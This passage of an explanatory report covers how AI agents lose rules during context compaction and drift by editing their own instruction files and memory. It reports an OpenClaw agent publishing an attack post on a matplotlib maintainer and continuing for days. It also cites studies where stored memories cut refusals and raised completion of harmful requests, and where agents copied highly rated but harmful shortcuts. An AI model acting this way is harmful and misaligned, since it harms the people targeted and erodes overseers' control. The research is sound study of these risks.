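| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Halve the length and keep safety rules word for word | 53% after one round |
| Ying and colleagues | None, as the researchers fixed the content | – | All or none, by design |
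| Salle and colleagues, program task | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex | Include constraints that should persist | About 69% in the first summary |
| Wang and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, Gemma 4, GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic or Pi prompt | 17% on average |

Survival rates differed most between real coding sessions, where 81% of constraints survived, and ConPACT, where 17% did. Many of the constraints in the coding sessions described the product itself, while those in ConPACT were unrelated to the surrounding material. This difference can't fully explain the gap, because when Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software issues, together with the histories of agents that had worked on those issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. The summarizing models were also smaller than those in most of the other studies.

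Losing the rule changed behaviour less often in that more natural test. After compaction, the model still chose the permitted option in 83% to 86% of two-choice questions, compared with 93% to 94% when the rule was added back. The agent had been following the rule while it worked, and the summary may have reflected that behaviour without stating the rule.

The studies also disagree on how safe a rule is without compaction. Chen found no violations while the rule was visible, but even the study's deliberately long context had only 5,900 tokens. With the full 100,000 tokens in ConPACT, gpt-oss-120b chose the permitted option only 59% to 71% of the time, compared with about half the time when it had never received the rule. Even without compaction, therefore, a model can overlook an instruction that is still in a long context.

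Chen concludes that the summarizing model matters more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. But the agent matters too, since the rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek. The scaffold also has an effect. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule after compaction in the main experiment, but did so in 70% of runs with LangMem, a ready-made tool for summarizing an agent's memory. A model that did well in one of these studies may therefore not do well in a designer's own product, and none of the studies tested the strongest models available by late 2026.

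### Keeping rules outside the summary

Telling the summarizing model to keep the rules preserved more constraints, but most still disappeared. When Wang and colleagues added such an instruction to Anthropic's prompt, the share of constraints that survived in the chat test rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with Qwen3.

Storing the rules separately and adding them back after every compaction works much better. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a small model reads each user message as it arrives and copies any lasting constraint into a list, which the scaffold attaches to each new summary. The lists captured 90% to 95% of constraints, and the agent's model then chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of questions, compared with 59% to 71% when it had the full history. The improvement probably came from placing the rules right before the question instead of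 100,000 tokens earlier. Compaction can therefore make an agent follow rules more reliably if the scaffold adds them back each time.

Chen calls the same idea constraint pinning. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens to the context. It did not make agents refuse too much, since they completed 99% of permitted requests with pinned rules, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the history.

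Pinning works only for rules that the software recognizes as rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every line of an agent's instructions by type and keep the rules and procedures unchanged. After five rounds of compaction, 96% of the rules remained. But some rules are written as plain statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin" in a medical agent's instructions. A classifier that judged lines by their type recognized only 62% of these rules. It recognized 90% when asked whether removing the line would make some action unsafe.

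The scaffold also has to remove instructions that the user withdraws. If she later tells the agent to go ahead and publish, but her earlier instruction to wait stays on the list, the agent will keep waiting. Wang and colleagues describe a list that adds new constraints and skips duplicates, but they don't explain how it would drop one that the user has withdrawn. People can also manipulate what an agent reads so that its summary omits a rule, and pinning does not stop every such attempt.

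Another approach is to check the summary before using it. In Slipstream, the agent continues from its full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. A judge model then compares the summary with the steps the agent took in the meantime and has it corrected if something those steps relied on is missing. This raised accuracy on coding and web research by up to 8.8 percentage points. The check probably protects prohibitions less well, because it covers only two to four steps on average. If none of them involves publishing, the judge model has little evidence that the rule about publishing is missing.

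The system prompt is the simplest place for rules known in advance, provided the scaffold preserves it. It doesn't help a user who thinks of a rule mid-session, because users usually can't edit the system prompt.

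## Agents that edit the files that define them

Rules in the system prompt survive compaction, but some agents can rewrite part of their own system prompt. OpenClaw, the personal agent that deleted the Meta director's emails, starts each session by loading text files from a folder on the user's computer. The agent can edit those files, so a sentence it adds in one session becomes part of its instructions in the next. As with compaction, no program scores the new version against the old one. The edits depend on the model's tendencies and on what the agent has been reading.

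### The files of an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, a page of its documentation, lists the files and when each one loads. These are the main ones:

| File | Contents | When it loads |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities and how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Personality, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md (optional) | The user's lasting preferences | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
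| MEMORY.md (optional) | Long-term facts and decisions | Only in the main, private session |
| Daily logs | What happened on each day | Today's and yesterday's, as a recommendation |

An earlier version of the documentation, *Agent workspace*, from when the software was called Clawdbot, also lists HEARTBEAT.md, a short optional checklist for when the software wakes the agent without a message from the user. The current list omits the file, but the wake-ups remain. In *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by the research group Bau Lab to its own agents, they happen about every 30 minutes.

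Where a rule is stored affects whether the agent receives it. If a user tells the agent never to publish without approval and the agent saves this in MEMORY.md, OpenClaw won't load the rule in a group chat. OpenClaw also cuts off long files when loading them, by default at 20,000 characters each, so a rule saved in a long file may not reach the model.

All of these files are in the folder where the agent's file tools work by default, so it can normally change any of them. The standard text even encourages this. In late November 2026, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* still ended with the statement that the file is "yours to evolve". It also still had the line "If you change this file, tell the user", which is the template's only protection against unnoticed edits and which the agent may also edit.

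The coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI read standing instruction files, usually called CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md. Both programs insert the file as a user message ahead of the task, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026). According to Claude Code's documentation, users should review their files periodically and remove outdated lines. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 code repositories, found that 52.7% of those with agent instructions gave agents rules about the instruction files themselves.

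### The case of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. Willison (2026) reported at the time that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long. The agent later published an apology. It produced the code, the post and the apology within 59 hours of continuous activity.

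The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week later. Shambaugh published the operator's explanation and the agent's SOUL.md in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in open-source scientific software. The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words, and when it reported a comment on its work, usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and responded to the complaints by telling the agent to "act more professional". In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator apologized to Shambaugh but did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack.

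The SOUL.md opens with "You're not a chatbot. You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Later lines call for strong opinions, support for free speech and plain speaking. A rule headed "Don't stand down" says, "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." Near the end, the file forbids being an asshole or leaking private information, then adds, "Everything else is fair game."

None of this instructs the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file looked. But Rathbun's file has no rule like the one in OpenClaw's current template that requires the agent to check before taking public actions nobody asked for. Such a rule might have prevented the attack.

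Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his own odds for each:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | 75% | It wrote long posts faster than a person could, with obvious factual errors, then apologized and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could send messages throughout the 59 hours, and took six days to come forward |
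| A person posed as an AI | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people often pose as agents online |

The speed and style of the posts are good evidence that a model wrote them, which counts against the third explanation. They don't do much to show whether the operator asked for them, because a five-word message could have produced the same posts at the same speed. The case for 75% over 20% rests more on the operator's account, the agent's comments on GitHub that corrective guidance came only afterwards, and the lack of any further attacks. Shambaugh's odds are a reasonable personal judgment, but he has no logs of the messages between the operator and the agent, and the odds could shift a lot if such logs appeared.

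### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

Even if the agent acted alone, its file could have become combative in two ways. The operator may have written it that way, which would make the attack a predictable result of careless configuration. Or the agent may have edited the file over many sessions until it included instructions for behaviour the operator never wanted, and only this would be drift. Shambaugh doesn't split his 75% between the two, and thinks the most likely explanation is a mixture, with some lines from the operator and some from the agent.

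The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and the free speech rule had entered the file. In a part of the statement quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, the operator guessed that "configuration drift" had occurred after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some Hacker News readers thought this was an excuse. Shambaugh cites an early estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. So even if the guess is right, the rules could have come from a person, which would count as sabotage if that person planted them deliberately.

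Shambaugh infers authorship partly from style. "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment" look like human mistakes, while many other lines resemble a model's writing, which he counts as evidence of self-editing. Another possible source of the model-like lines is a prompt in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, which users can paste into a chat to have the agent rewrite its SOUL.md. Six of Rathbun's rules match the prompt closely, including the ones on brevity, humour and swearing. The prompt was public by 11 February, when the Chinese technology blogger 蚁工厂 (2026) posted a copy.

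There is no evidence that this operator used the prompt. If the operator did, the agent would have made the edits in a single step at the operator's request, which matches neither of Shambaugh's two routes. The prompt also instructs the agent to delete every rule that could appear in an employee handbook, and a rule about checking before taking public actions could easily qualify.

Neither "Don't stand down" nor the free speech rule has a counterpart in the prompt. In the copy of the file on The Shamblog, "Don't stand down" is the only rule with curly apostrophes. Shambaugh points out that the operator's statement has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones, so the operator may have typed or pasted that rule. This is weak evidence, because an agent can copy curly apostrophes from a web page.

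The line asking the agent to report its edits doesn't help much either. The operator mentioned no such report, which could mean that the agent never edited the file, edited it without saying so, or sent a message that the operator skipped. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, so the published text may not be the text it had loaded when it wrote the post.

A dated history of the file would show when each line appeared, and the session logs from those times would probably show who wrote it. Without these records, a reader can't tell from the final text whether an operator wrote a combative file, the agent drifted, or someone pasted in a prompt. Current versions of OpenClaw automatically set up version control in new workspaces if the software for it is installed, but whether each change is recorded depends on the user's instructions.

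A history alone wouldn't prove that "Don't stand down" caused the attack. Proving that would require repeating the rejection many times on the same model, with and without the rule. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it isn't clear which model to test.

### Why instruction files keep growing

Most instruction files change less dramatically, by getting longer. Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 public code repositories in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its life, and the median file ended with 39. Both people and agents make these edits, so only part of the growth comes from systems rewriting their own instructions.

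Projects removed 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared in mass rewrites, where one saved change removed at least three quarters of a file. They rarely removed instructions one at a time. Chakrabarti examined 52 files before and after their first mass rewrite and found that the instruction count grew by 2.8% per change before it and 4.8% after.

Apart from mass rewrites, the older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. An instruction is safe to delete only if nothing depends on it, which is hard to test. If two instructions both make the agent run the tests, removing either one does no harm, but removing both does. Ruling out every such overlap among 39 instructions would mean testing 2³⁹ combinations, or about 550 billion. Someone who remembers why an instruction was added only needs to check whether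 that reason still applies.

The model behind this is

h(a) ≈ e^(−ba) × s(a),

where h(a) is the chance that the next change deletes an instruction that has already been through a changes. The first factor is the chance that the reason is still recoverable, with b as the rate of forgetting, and s(a) is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary. Because the first factor shrinks so quickly, the chances of deletion add up to a finite total however long the project lasts, and some instructions are never deleted. Chakrabarti estimates that half of the reasons are lost after 3.1 changes and that 74.5% of instructions stay for good. A project that adds four instructions with every change would then keep about three of them, and its file would grow without limit.

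Other explanations fit less well. Older instructions are deleted less often than newer ones, the opposite of what one would expect if people mainly deleted outdated instructions. A statistical model which assumed that old instructions survive because the bad ones were deleted early fitted the data poorly. People deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, as one would expect if knowing the reason for an instruction makes it easier to delete. All of this evidence is observational, and several causes could be at work together.

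*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a study in which most .cursorrules files, the instruction files of the coding tool Cursor, never changed after someone added them. This is consistent with Chakrabarti, who could measure growth only in files with more than one version. For files that do change, *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) also found far more additions than deletions. Developers added 685 headings for lists of dos and don'ts and deleted 145.

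Limiting a file's length may only move the text elsewhere. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a project whose AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. The developer then capped its size, and it shrank to 1,435 words by day 41. But rules moved into skills and other files, and the total rule text tripled over the 41 days, from 4,921 words to 15,122, despite a manual clean-up.

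### Recording the reason for a rule

If forgotten reasons cause the growth, writing the reasons down should stop it. Programmers already record reasons in comments, notes in the code that the computer ignores. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the repositories Chakrabarti studied included a reason, so he tested the idea in an experiment built from IFEval, the set of checkable instructions used in the PrefPO study.

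He hid each item's instructions from the optimizer model and gave it only a vague summary of the task. In every round, the task model answered using the current prompt, a program reported failures in general terms, and the optimizer model edited the prompt. In one version of the experiment, the optimizer model could attach a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that led to the instruction, the suspected cause, and how well the instruction had worked since. The optimizer model saw these comments in later rounds, but the task model never did.

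After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments had 211.3% more instructions than the hidden originals, while those with comments had 1.4% more. Both kinds of prompt met only 44.0% of the hidden requirements, compared with 85.6% for the originals. The comments stopped the growth but didn't help the optimizer model discover what the task required.

In a shorter experiment, comments taken from unrelated tasks also kept prompts short, but the share of requirements the prompts met was 5.1 percentage points lower, so the content of the comments mattered. More capable models needed the comments more. Without comments, Claude Opus 5 wrote prompts with 6.7 times as many instructions as the originals, compared with 1.7 times for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

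Chakrabarti also tried this on instruction files from 11 real repositories, using a model to reconstruct the reasons from the edit history. These figures show how often answers satisfied the instructions that applied to them:

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own mass rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the project's own mass rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
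| Pruned by a model without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by a model with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

Pruning with comments clearly beat both other ways of shortening the file, but it deleted just 17% of the instructions and was only 2.1 points better than leaving the file unchanged. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and exempting safety instructions, because a model may delete a rule whose reason still holds. Recording reasons would also help with authorship, since a note beside "Don't stand down" could have shown what prompted it.

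### Stale instructions that nobody repairs

An instruction can stop matching its designer's intent without being edited if the project around it changes. This isn't drift in the strict sense, but the agent still receives an instruction that its designer would no longer give. In Codex CLI's own repository, an instruction to update a document stayed in an AGENTS.md file for 24 days after someone deleted the document. An automatic check of 356 public repositories found signs of similar outdated references in 23.0% of them.

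In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to outdated instructions. They took one from each of three active projects: a command for running tests in a folder that had moved, the old location of some code, and a procedure for adding a component in a folder that no longer existed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 then fixed 22 planted bugs with the instruction left stale, corrected or removed, across 732 runs.

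An outdated instruction affected the agents only when the task called for it. They used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the old folder from the procedure in 55 of 80. They never used the outdated code location, because none of the bugs required it.

The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run whichever version they had, so measuring success alone would have missed the problem. The stale test command found no tests to run, but this failure was hidden because the agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the system reported that program's success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale command, its first check of the finished fix tested nothing. The stale command also raised Sonnet's typical number of tool calls per run from 5.8 to 7.8. The study detected no difference in effort for the other instructions or for Haiku.

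Deleting the stale line helped less than correcting it. Without the procedure, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. Without the test command, Sonnet made as many tool calls as it had with the wrong command, because it had to work out how to run the tests.

In 130 of the 133 runs where agents followed a stale line, they found the right path, usually within a few steps. They mentioned the mismatch in their final message in only 21 of those runs and never suggested correcting the file. No agent edited an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would start with the same mistake.

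Leaving the file alone was defensible, since the request was only to fix a bug. An agent that rewrites its standing instructions without being asked creates the same problem that makes the Rathbun case so hard to work out. Reporting the outdated line would have alerted the user without an unrequested edit, and Sonnet sometimes did this. It named the missing test folder in 17 of the 20 runs where the bug report identified the faulty function, but in none of the 20 where the report was vague. In the first group, it usually ran the stale command to check its finished fix. In the second, it ran the command early, to reproduce the bug.

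## Whether values change under repeated self-editing

An agent that can edit its own files can change its procedures and also its values, meaning the general priorities that guide it across tasks, such as honesty, caution or a readiness to refuse harmful requests. Each edit may be reasonable, such as a line about giving more direct answers or a note that customers like quick fixes, but many such edits may add up to values the designer never chose. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, calls this compositional drift and considers it the main danger with self-modifying agents, ahead of sudden misalignment. The MJ Rathbun case may be an example, but nobody can tell without a history of the agent's files. Experiments can record every change, and four have tested different parts of the claim.

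### How small edits could add up

Suppose a number v measures how cautious the dishwasher assistant's instructions make it, and each self-edit changes v by

change = e + a(d − v) + f.

Here e is a random error that averages zero. The model's default, d, is how cautious it would be without instructions, and a is the share of the remaining gap that each edit closes. The last term, f, is a steady push towards whatever earns good feedback.

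If edits introduce only random errors, caution follows a random walk. With a typical error of 1 unit, 100 edits move it by about √100 = 10 units in an unpredictable direction. If there is only a pull towards the model's default, and each edit closes 10% of the remaining gap, 12% of the difference between the designer's choice and the default remains after 20 edits. If there is only a push from feedback of 0.2 units per edit, caution moves 20 units in 100 edits, twice the typical distance of the random walk. Yet someone who reviews one edit at a time would struggle to notice this push, because it is a fifth of the size of a typical random error.

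Experiments can distinguish these mechanisms. If values change at random, copies of the same agent diverge over time. If values are pulled towards the model's defaults, agents built on the same model become more similar, even if their designers gave them different values. If feedback drives the change, agents move towards whatever it rewards, so changing the feedback should change the direction of drift.

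### Models that rewrote their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted it or declared that it needed no further changes. One version let the model do whatever it liked, while the other two asked it to make itself happier or better and let it decide what those words meant. Each model did three runs of each version, for 54 in total. Stroganov normally allowed up to 20 rewrites, but extended one GPT-4o run to 101 to see whether it would stop, and it did not.

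The table shows how many of the three runs in each condition ended because the model decided to stop.

| Model | Free choice | Happier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the objective. The results clearly support this for the two Claude models and GPT-4o, but the objective made a large difference for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1. Claude Opus 4.5 was also more critical of its own drafts than GPT-4o, rejecting 71.6% of them compared with 3.6%.

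The stated values were fairly stable. In a comparison of each run's first and last prompts, honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. No model adopted deception, manipulation or power as a goal. Individual terms were less stable, and 22 of the 54 runs dropped their vocabulary for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. One Claude Sonnet run ended with an eight-word prompt, "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

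Asking for a happier model also shifted the prompts' focus away from the user. On average, 99% of a run's prompts mentioned the user when the goal was a better model, but only 31% did when the goal was a happier one. A company running a support assistant would probably consider this a serious change, even though honesty and curiosity remained.

The results show signs of both a random walk and a pull towards defaults. When trying to become better, GPT-4o typically replaced about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt at each step without making the prompt much longer. But each model's final prompts shared more value terms with one another (average overlap 0.59) than with those of other models (0.48). Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values, without any rewriting, and each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to any other model's.

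Every run began with an empty prompt, so there were no designer's values to lose. The experiment shows where models tend to drift when left alone, but not how quickly an assigned value would disappear. It also excluded outside feedback, so it couldn't test the effect of feedback.

The run with 101 rewrites is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the edits were cosmetic and the values might not survive as many substantial ones. For 20 of the rewrites, Stroganov generated answers to the same question under the old and new prompts and had GPT-4o judge them blind. GPT-4o showed no consistent preference in any of the 20 comparisons. In one typical rewrite, GPT-4o kept all eight sections and changed adjectives, such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded", but described the result as a "remarkable evolution".

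The comparison also tested each prompt only against the previous one, so, like HAPO's retention check, it could miss gradual changes in behavior. Some models did make real changes, but not always good ones. GPT-5.1 chose the answer from its older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from its newer prompt in 3. The models seemed poorly equipped to notice this. None of their 631 notes about tests and decisions mentioned that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

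Each condition had only three runs, so the exact rates are uncertain. The vendors may also have added hidden instructions. The larger limitation is that Stroganov measured values in the text of the prompts, and a model can become less honest even if its prompt still contains the word "honesty".

### Value statements that agents could revise

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) measured what agents did with values that people had chosen for them. Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 coding sessions and read an instruction file at the start of each. The file contained a short value statement based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The "openness" statement favoured bold changes over safe ones, while "conservation" favoured proven approaches over new ones. Other agents received self-enhancement values,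 self-transcendence values, an irrelevant text of similar length, or a sentence stating that they had no values.

In the main experiments, the software restored the original values statement before every session, and the statements clearly affected the agents' behavior. In a contest problem about drawing a polygon, every openness agent settled on a more flexible search method, while every conservation agent kept to a simpler one that works column by column. Across six tasks, openness agents scored higher than agents without values, and conservation agents scored lower.

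Liang and colleagues then repeated the polygon task and let agents revise their value statements in each session. These are the average scores over ten runs:

| Starting values | Fixed statement | Revisable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

The gap between the best and worst of the six groups shrank to a third of its original size. Openness fell and conservation rose, both moving towards the score of agents that started with no values. Both changes were statistically significant, and the other groups showed no detectable change. In a preliminary reading, most of the revised statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

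This looks like a pull towards the model's defaults. Feedback could explain why the conservation agents improved, since they could see their practice scores and may have dropped the caution that was holding them back. But it doesn't easily explain why the openness agents got worse.

The fall in the openness score may not reflect a change in values. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement twice, once as a list of strict rules and once as a list of outcomes to reward. Both versions were longer but kept the same priorities, and their scores fell to 559,659 and 561,063, nearly as far as with self-revision. A longer or differently worded statement might therefore be enough to lower the score.

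Revising conservation values could still involve a loss, despite the higher score. Models that reviewed the finished programs rated those written under fixed conservation values as easier to maintain, on average, than those written under openness. A designer might have chosen conservation for that reason and might not welcome a revision that gave up some caution for a 5% higher score. Liang and colleagues tested revisable values on only one task, which gave agents no opportunity to harm anyone.

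### What memory does to conduct

*Your Agent May Misevolve* tested safety directly. After the coding agent stored strategies from ordinary software tasks, its refusal rate fell to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it completed, called the attack success rate, rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in completed harm. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-480B, and only the text in its context changed, not the model's weights.

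Shao and colleagues also tested whether agents learn bad rules from feedback. They wrote 40 short histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing an agent's past actions and their ratings. Then they gave the agent a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one medical case, the agent reassured the user and suggested deep breathing, although the user had been shot. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose such harmful actions in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested did so.

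The 60% measures how models respond to a history with a tempting shortcut in it, not how often such a history would arise. A simulation of 100 customer service conversations is more informative about the latter. The agent behaved safely for the first 50 or so. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and stored the lesson that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60 it was offering refunds where it shouldn't. Feedback led to this change, but through one incident instead of many small edits. The result also comes from only one simulated sequence with an older open model.

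Another part of the study is less directly about values. When agents wrote software tools and reused them in a later task with a security risk, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. About half of these failures came from a flaw in the tool, and the rest came from agents using a sound tool carelessly.

Later studies found similar effects in newer models. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with lessons from harmless tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate for harmful browser tasks rose from 17% to 22%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 48% to 64%. In household tasks, the rates rose early and stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. Mao and colleagues tested agents that saved skills. In 17 of 21 combinations of agent and method, these agents caused more harm on malicious tasks than agents that saved nothing. A skill saved from one successful run could include an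 unsafe step along with a useful procedure.

*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports that in environments designed to reward rule-breaking, feedback soon moved initially aligned models towards unaligned behaviour. Current alignment training gave only limited protection.

The simplest countermeasure, the instruction to treat memories only as references, had restored some of the coding agent's refusals. It also lowered that agent's attack success rate from 20.6% to 13.1% and, in the tests with rated histories, the average rate of harmful shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. This is a real improvement from one sentence of text, but most of the harm remains. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a retest in which no defence worked consistently, and concludes that instructions in the prompt give only superficial protection.

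Checking each memory before the agent stores it may work better. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a method that tries to show that a proposed memory would do harm, and rejects the memory if it succeeds. In its best settings, 2.5% to 4.5% of updates were harmful, and the agent's performance still improved by 9% to 12%. Each proposed memory typically needed 20 to 40 calls to the checking program, which might be too many for an agent that takes notes after every conversation.

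### Restoring the file but keeping the memory

Tallam tested whether restoring the old version of an agent's personality file is enough to undo the effects of a bad edit. The original file described a careful agent that asks questions and admits uncertainty. The edited version described a concise, decisive agent that gives few caveats. Tallam wrote both, so the agent did not edit its own file, but it did decide what to store in memory. While the edited file was active, the agent received five messages from users who wanted fast, confident answers.

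Four versions of the agent then gave advice on five difficult decisions, such as whether to install a security patch that might break a customer's system. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7.

| File | Memory | Decisive style | Awareness of uncertainty | Match with the current file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | None | 7.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
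| Edited | Kept | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the file brought the agent only part of the way back. Tallam expresses what remained as a share of the original shift:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

About two-thirds of the change in style therefore survived, but anyone who checked only the file would have found exactly the text the designer had approved.

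The experiment doesn't show that the edited file caused the lasting change. The stored messages asked for speed and few caveats, and an agent with the original file might have become just as decisive after reading them. A fifth version with the original file and the same messages would have settled this. The change also may not have been entirely bad, since the users had asked for it. The figure of 0.68 comes from five tasks and a single judge model, so a repetition could easily produce a different one.

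A follow-up by Tallam used ten tasks and two models. Instead of using a judge, it measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the original agent's answer. After the file was restored, about 80% of the shift remained for both GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Tallam warns that this apparent replication can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of adding any text to the context. The memory consisted of 50 general technical questions and answers written in advance, so it could hardly have preserved the influence of the edited file. The follow-up also compared each of the original agent's answers with itself, so the difference was always zero and gave no estimate of how much answers vary without any edit.

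Other studies make it plausible that memory can undo a repair. When *MemEvoBench* (2026) removed a memory that simulated a long period of harmful learning, attacks succeeded much less often. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that long coding sessions changed the tone and self-description of models from several companies, and that compaction did not reliably reverse these changes. Those models had read another model's sessions, so the effect of their own sessions is still unknown.

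Tallam argues that memory is harder to govern than the personality file and gives a rough formula for the difficulty:

difficulty = rate of change × effect on behaviour × (1 − reversibility) / observability.

A small constant in the denominator keeps the result finite. With Tallam's illustrative values, the personality file scores 0.02 and memory scores 0.61. The file scores lower, even though it changes more often, because people can easily read and restore it. The inputs are guesses, so the exact scores mean little, but the ranking seems right for an agent like OpenClaw, whose SOUL.md is a single page and whose memory can run to months of daily logs.

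To undo a change fully, a designer would have to restore the agent's memory from the same date as the file, losing any useful facts the agent had learned since. Few teams seem ready to do this. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, teams do not yet routinely keep records for rolling an agent back or test for what remains afterwards.

### Stated values and conduct

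The models in Stroganov's study kept honesty in their prompts, while the coding agent's refusals in Shao's *Your Agent May Misevolve* fell by almost half. Both results can be right because the experiments allowed different things to change. Stroganov's models had no users to please and no record of past tasks, so little drew them away from their defaults. Shao's agents had memories of what had worked and, in the customer service tests, ratings that rewarded the wrong action.

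A memory can also change how an AI system behaves without contradicting any stated value, such as honesty or care. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which a stored lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on browser tasks, they attributed 54.5% of these cases to ordinary step-by-step procedures and another 36.4% to actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in the one at hand.

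The dishwasher assistant could drift in the same way. Its personality file might still require honest answers, while its memory contains the note "Customers give five stars when I offer a definite fix." The assistant would then have a reason to guess, and a designer who reads only the personality file would see no change. She would need to test what the assistant does when the manual has no answer.

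None of the four studies tracked both stated values and conduct through a long series of self-edits. The closest case is Tallam's restored agent, whose answers scored only 3.6 out of 7 for matching its file, but the experimenter made the edits, not the agent.

In the most direct test of self-edited personality files, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, OpenClaw agents took part in Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and changed their own SOUL files. The success rate of attacks on them then fell by 3.33% to 20%, depending on the model. The paper attributes this to what the agents had read, since 38% of the top posts were about safety or attacks. The test covered only open models and only changes to the SOUL file, not to the agents' other memory. If this explanation is correct, agents that read mostly quarrels might change for the worse, as MJ Rathbun's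 operator suspected.

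## How to audit a rewritten instruction

A designer who suspects that her assistant has started guessing can test it on questions the manual doesn't cover. An audit also has to find changes she doesn't suspect, and no single check finds them all. The procedure below starts before the optimizer runs, because requirements written afterwards tend to describe whatever the optimizer produced.

| Step | What it detects | What it misses |
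|---|---|---|
| 1. List the requirements | Nothing alone, but later steps depend on the list | Requirements nobody thinks of |
| 2. Freeze a test set | Overfitting | A metric that rewards the wrong thing |
| 3. Compare both prompts item by item under deployment settings | Lost requirements, scored or unscored | Unlisted requirements and very rare violations |
| 4. Grade again with another judge model or with people | Wording that exploits the original judge model | Mistakes that both graders make |
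| 5. Read the prompt and remove its sections one at a time | Visible exploits, needless restrictions and harmful rules | Effects that need several sections together |
| 6. Log every edit with its reason | Slow change over many edits, and its author | Reasons that are false |
| 7. Restore the old version with and without memory | Drift stored in memory | Which memory is responsible |

### Before the optimizer runs

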